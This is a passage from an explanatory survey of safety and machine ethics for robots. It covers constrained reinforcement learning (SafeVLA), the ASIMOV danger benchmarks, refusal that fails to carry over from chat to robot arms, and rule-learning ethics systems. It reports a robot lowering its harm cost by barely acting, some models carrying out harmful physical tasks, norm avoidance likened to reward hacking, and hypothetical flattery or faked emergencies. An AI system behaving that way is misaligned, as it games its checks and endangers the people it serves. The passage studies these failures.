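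Tayal and Nambi count a run as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. By this stricter measure, their robot succeeded in 49 per cent of the find-and-pick-up runs, compared with 34 per cent for SafeVLA. Over five tasks, success rose by an average of 13 percentage points. They report that the safety cost fell by an average of 57 per cent, but their figures for the separate tasks average 47 per cent. In three of the five tasks, the robot still failed or violated a constraint more than half the time. All five tasks are simulated, and they name physical robots as the next step. The finished robot also runs without a safety filter, so the objection in *VLSA* applies to it too.

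A low safety cost can also mislead because the robot may simply have moved less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a simulated course on which none of 1,000 test runs completed any of the seven stages. Across six training methods, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.98, so the apparently safer robots had mostly moved less. A harm limit is therefore a proxy that a robot can satisfy by doing nothing. For this reason, *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of steering SafeVLA's robot as it acts, assesses cost alongside task completion and run length.

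SafeVLA's success rates show that its robot does more than stand still. When Zhang and colleagues gave it tasks it couldn't complete, it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then largely stop. Its cost on these tasks was 2.2 per run, against 71.7 for FLaRe.

### Recognising a dangerous instruction

Limits on accidental damage don't help much if the user asks the robot to cause damage. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether the models that control robots recognise danger. The first version, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), used questions about images and written scenarios, some drawn from real injury reports. ASIMOV-2.0, introduced later that year in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added video and questions such as when someone could last have prevented an injury. It also tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such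 as which items it may handle.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating deployed robots, none of the models tested on ASIMOV-2.0 reasoned well enough about the limits of a particular robot's body. *ARC* also reports that models understood danger better from text than from video, and that small models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The first gap matters because a robot has to react to what its cameras show, and the second because it may lose its connection to the cloud.

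Parada (2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests a model that plans a task and delegates the movements to a second model. The planner should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's new planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear. The same model identified the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is impressive for a planner, but a delay of about a second could matter if coffee is spilling onto someone's hand. Google ran these tests on its own model.

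A model that recognises danger in a test may still carry out a dangerous task. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how often language models refuse five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and while controlling a real two-armed robot. It concludes that refusal does not carry over to robot control. The previous section described the same worry about models that behave well in a chat but may not once they have tools.

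Some models still refuse some tasks when they control a robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four of these tasks to six models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Developers trained these language models for general use, and nobody in these experiments rewarded the robot for behaving ethically, so these experiments test whether earlier training carries over to a physical robot.

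### What physical safety leaves out

The pharmacy robot could steal the medicine without bumping into anyone, and it would get a cost of 0 under SafeVLA's list of hazards. It would also get 0 for rolling carefully around a customer who had collapsed, but 1 if it knocked over a vase on its way to help. Physical safety is part of ethics, because a decent robot doesn't hurt people by accident. But a limit on damage doesn't cover honesty, property or promises, and it can't require a robot to help.

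A designer could add penalties for theft and for passing by an injured person, but that would bring back the problem of listing everything in advance. In three other projects, the systems learn from cases that someone has judged and express what they learn as principles or reasons that people can read.

### A principle for an eldercare robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a robot to remind elderly people to take their medicine. If someone refuses a dose, the robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal, remind the person again later or notify a doctor. By 2010 they had put the program into Nao, a small humanoid robot, making Nao one of the few physical machines to have used an ethical principle learned from examples.

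One approach scores each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Ethicists say which action is right in a few cases where they agree. A program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that fits all their verdicts. In an earlier system for medical advice, four judged cases were enough to produce a rule that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases of that type. The rule was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

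A doctor tells the robot when each dose is due, how much good it does, and how much harm missing it could cause and how quickly. The robot updates the scores as the hours pass and acts when the principle favours acting. It would soon report a missed heart drug, though perhaps never a missed vitamin.

Because there are few examples, each one matters. Suppose no case had involved a patient who stood to lose only a slight benefit. The verdicts would then fit both a rule that the robot should challenge patients over any loss of benefit and a rule that it should do so only over severe losses, and the program could pick the wrong one. A mistaken verdict could do more damage. If the ethicists wrongly approved challenging a fully autonomous patient, the program could fit that verdict only by weakening the condition that protects autonomy, and the robot might then pester every patient who had made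 a free choice. A doctor could at least read the resulting rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a table of Q-values.

The method needs verdicts on which ethicists agree, so it avoids disputed cases. That seems workable for medicine reminders, where only a few actions and duties matter. A household robot would have to handle many more of both, and someone would have to identify which duties were at stake before the program could weigh them.

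### Reasons learned from correction

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, lets the agent learn while it acts. In the example, a simulated robot must carry a package across a narrow bridge. It might push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and anyone in the water soon drowns unless the robot rescues them.

The agent stores its moral knowledge as default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them:

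- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

The agent can also learn which rule takes priority when it can't obey both. At each step it checks which facts hold, works out its obligations and passes them to specialised parts of the program. One part can block any movement that would push someone off the bridge, and another is a network trained by reinforcement learning to carry out rescues. The agent learns how to rescue someone from reward, but a rule determines when it has to. This division also deals with the gap in SafeVLA, because a duty to help becomes a task that can interrupt the delivery.

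The rules come from a moral judge, who might represent the people affected by the robot. An agent without a rule about rescue ignores a drowning person and carries on with its delivery. The judge then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. Dargasz expects the rule to apply wherever the same facts hold, so the agent wouldn't need a new correction for each similar case. However, someone has to be in danger before the agent learns the rule, unless it learns in simulation. The agent also needs a built-in way to detect the relevant fact. If its program can't represent "someone is trapped in a fire", no correction will teach it to help that person.

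A mistaken correction would spread just as easily. If the judge wrongly ranked delivering a package above rescuing people, the agent would leave people to drown at every bridge. However, an inspector could find and delete the faulty ranking.

Even a plausible ranking can be too crude. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue above not pushing, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. But in this scenario the person it pushes will also drown unless the robot gets there in time. Whether the push is defensible depends on whether the robot can save both people, which can't be determined from the facts "someone is on the bridge" and "someone is in the water".

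Dargasz reports promising first results, along with limitations, from an entirely simulated prototype. Even the moral judge is a program that follows fixed rules. The experiments can show that the agent learns from consistent corrections, but not how it would cope with people who contradict one another or change their minds.

### Pinocchio and the exceptions to a norm

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) compares a reward-seeking agent to Pinocchio, the puppet who needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. In the paper's system, advisors representing different stakeholders supervise the agent by arguing about whether a norm applies in the present situation. An argument can defeat a norm, and a further argument can restore it. For example, a taxi must not speed, but a passenger's urgent need for a hospital might justify speeding, and ice on the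 road might rule it out again.

This pipeline is closer to reward-based learning than the other two. Alcaraz uses explicit reasoning to decide whether a norm applies, but the agent learns to comply with it through reinforcement learning. The explicit reasoning lets someone who disagrees with a verdict see which argument produced it.

Writing all the arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. The advisors may never learn that speeding is acceptable in a medical emergency if the data contain no such cases, and the taxi will then keep to the limit even when its passenger is dying. If a few faulty records show speeding as acceptable whenever the taxi is empty, the algorithm might extract a false exception, and the agent would have a strong incentive to use it.

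Even correct exceptions to a norm can be exploited. An agent may technically obey every norm by bringing about a situation in which an inconvenient one no longer applies, as the pharmacy robot would if it invented a medical emergency to jump the queue. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and likens it to reward hacking. An optimiser can therefore still get around what its designer intended when the norms are explicit, though Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem. The test environments include versions of a simulated taxi, so this work hasn't been tried on a physical robot either.

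### Learning from other people's pain

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, reject rules imposed from outside and want a robot's morality to grow out of its own experience, as a child's does. They list seven competences that such a robot would need:

- values of its own, rooted in its body
- development through interaction with people
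- social emotions such as shame and pride
- learning by watching others
- a grasp of cause and responsibility
- knowledge of what its actions lead to
- an understanding of other people's goals

In the basic scene described by Balkenius and colleagues, a robot watches one person hit another. The victim cries out, the robot recognises the cry as a sign of pain, and it lowers the value it assigns to hitting. They suggest that the robot could do this through Q-learning, using the victim's reaction in place of a reward for its own action. The robot could then learn that hitting is wrong without hitting anyone. It could also learn to expect bad behaviour from the attacker and step in sooner next time.

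A robot like this would learn nothing from a victim who suffers in silence, and it could draw the wrong lesson from a child who cries during a vaccination. The competences concerned with causes, consequences and goals are meant to help in such cases, for instance by letting the robot tell a playful punch from a malicious one. Balkenius and colleagues also cite a 1961 experiment in which young children who watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A doll shows no pain, so the children saw the attack without a victim's reaction.

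The paper is an outline and presents no robot with all seven competences. It also assumes that the robot will care about other people's reactions in the right way. A robot that learned to value signs of happiness could flatter people, and one that learned to avoid signs of distress could leave the room when someone is upset.

### Should robots make moral decisions at all?

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had yet given good reasons for building artificial moral agents, and that companies should not sell any until someone did. They pointed out that a machine can work in a morally sensitive place without making the moral decisions there. A hospital could use a robot to carry medicine and have a nurse deal with a patient who refuses a dose. Many of the systems above failed because of one missing case, so this is sensible advice for anyone deciding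 where to use a robot.

The usual reply is that some machines already face such decisions. Dargasz points to the driverless cars that companies such as Waymo operate on public roads. A car that has to choose how much room to leave a cyclist can't ask a person in time. Its designers could give it a fixed rule, so the example doesn't show that the car should reason about ethics. But they would then have to choose the rule, and it may fail in a situation they didn't foresee.

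Keeping a general-purpose robot away from moral questions is harder still, because its users can raise them at any time. A robot that obeys spoken instructions in a kitchen may be asked to hurt someone, and it needs at least enough moral competence to refuse or to stop and ask. Asking is often best, and ASIMOV-Agentic rewards models for asking at the right times. It works less well in the bridge case, where the person in the water may drown before anyone replies.
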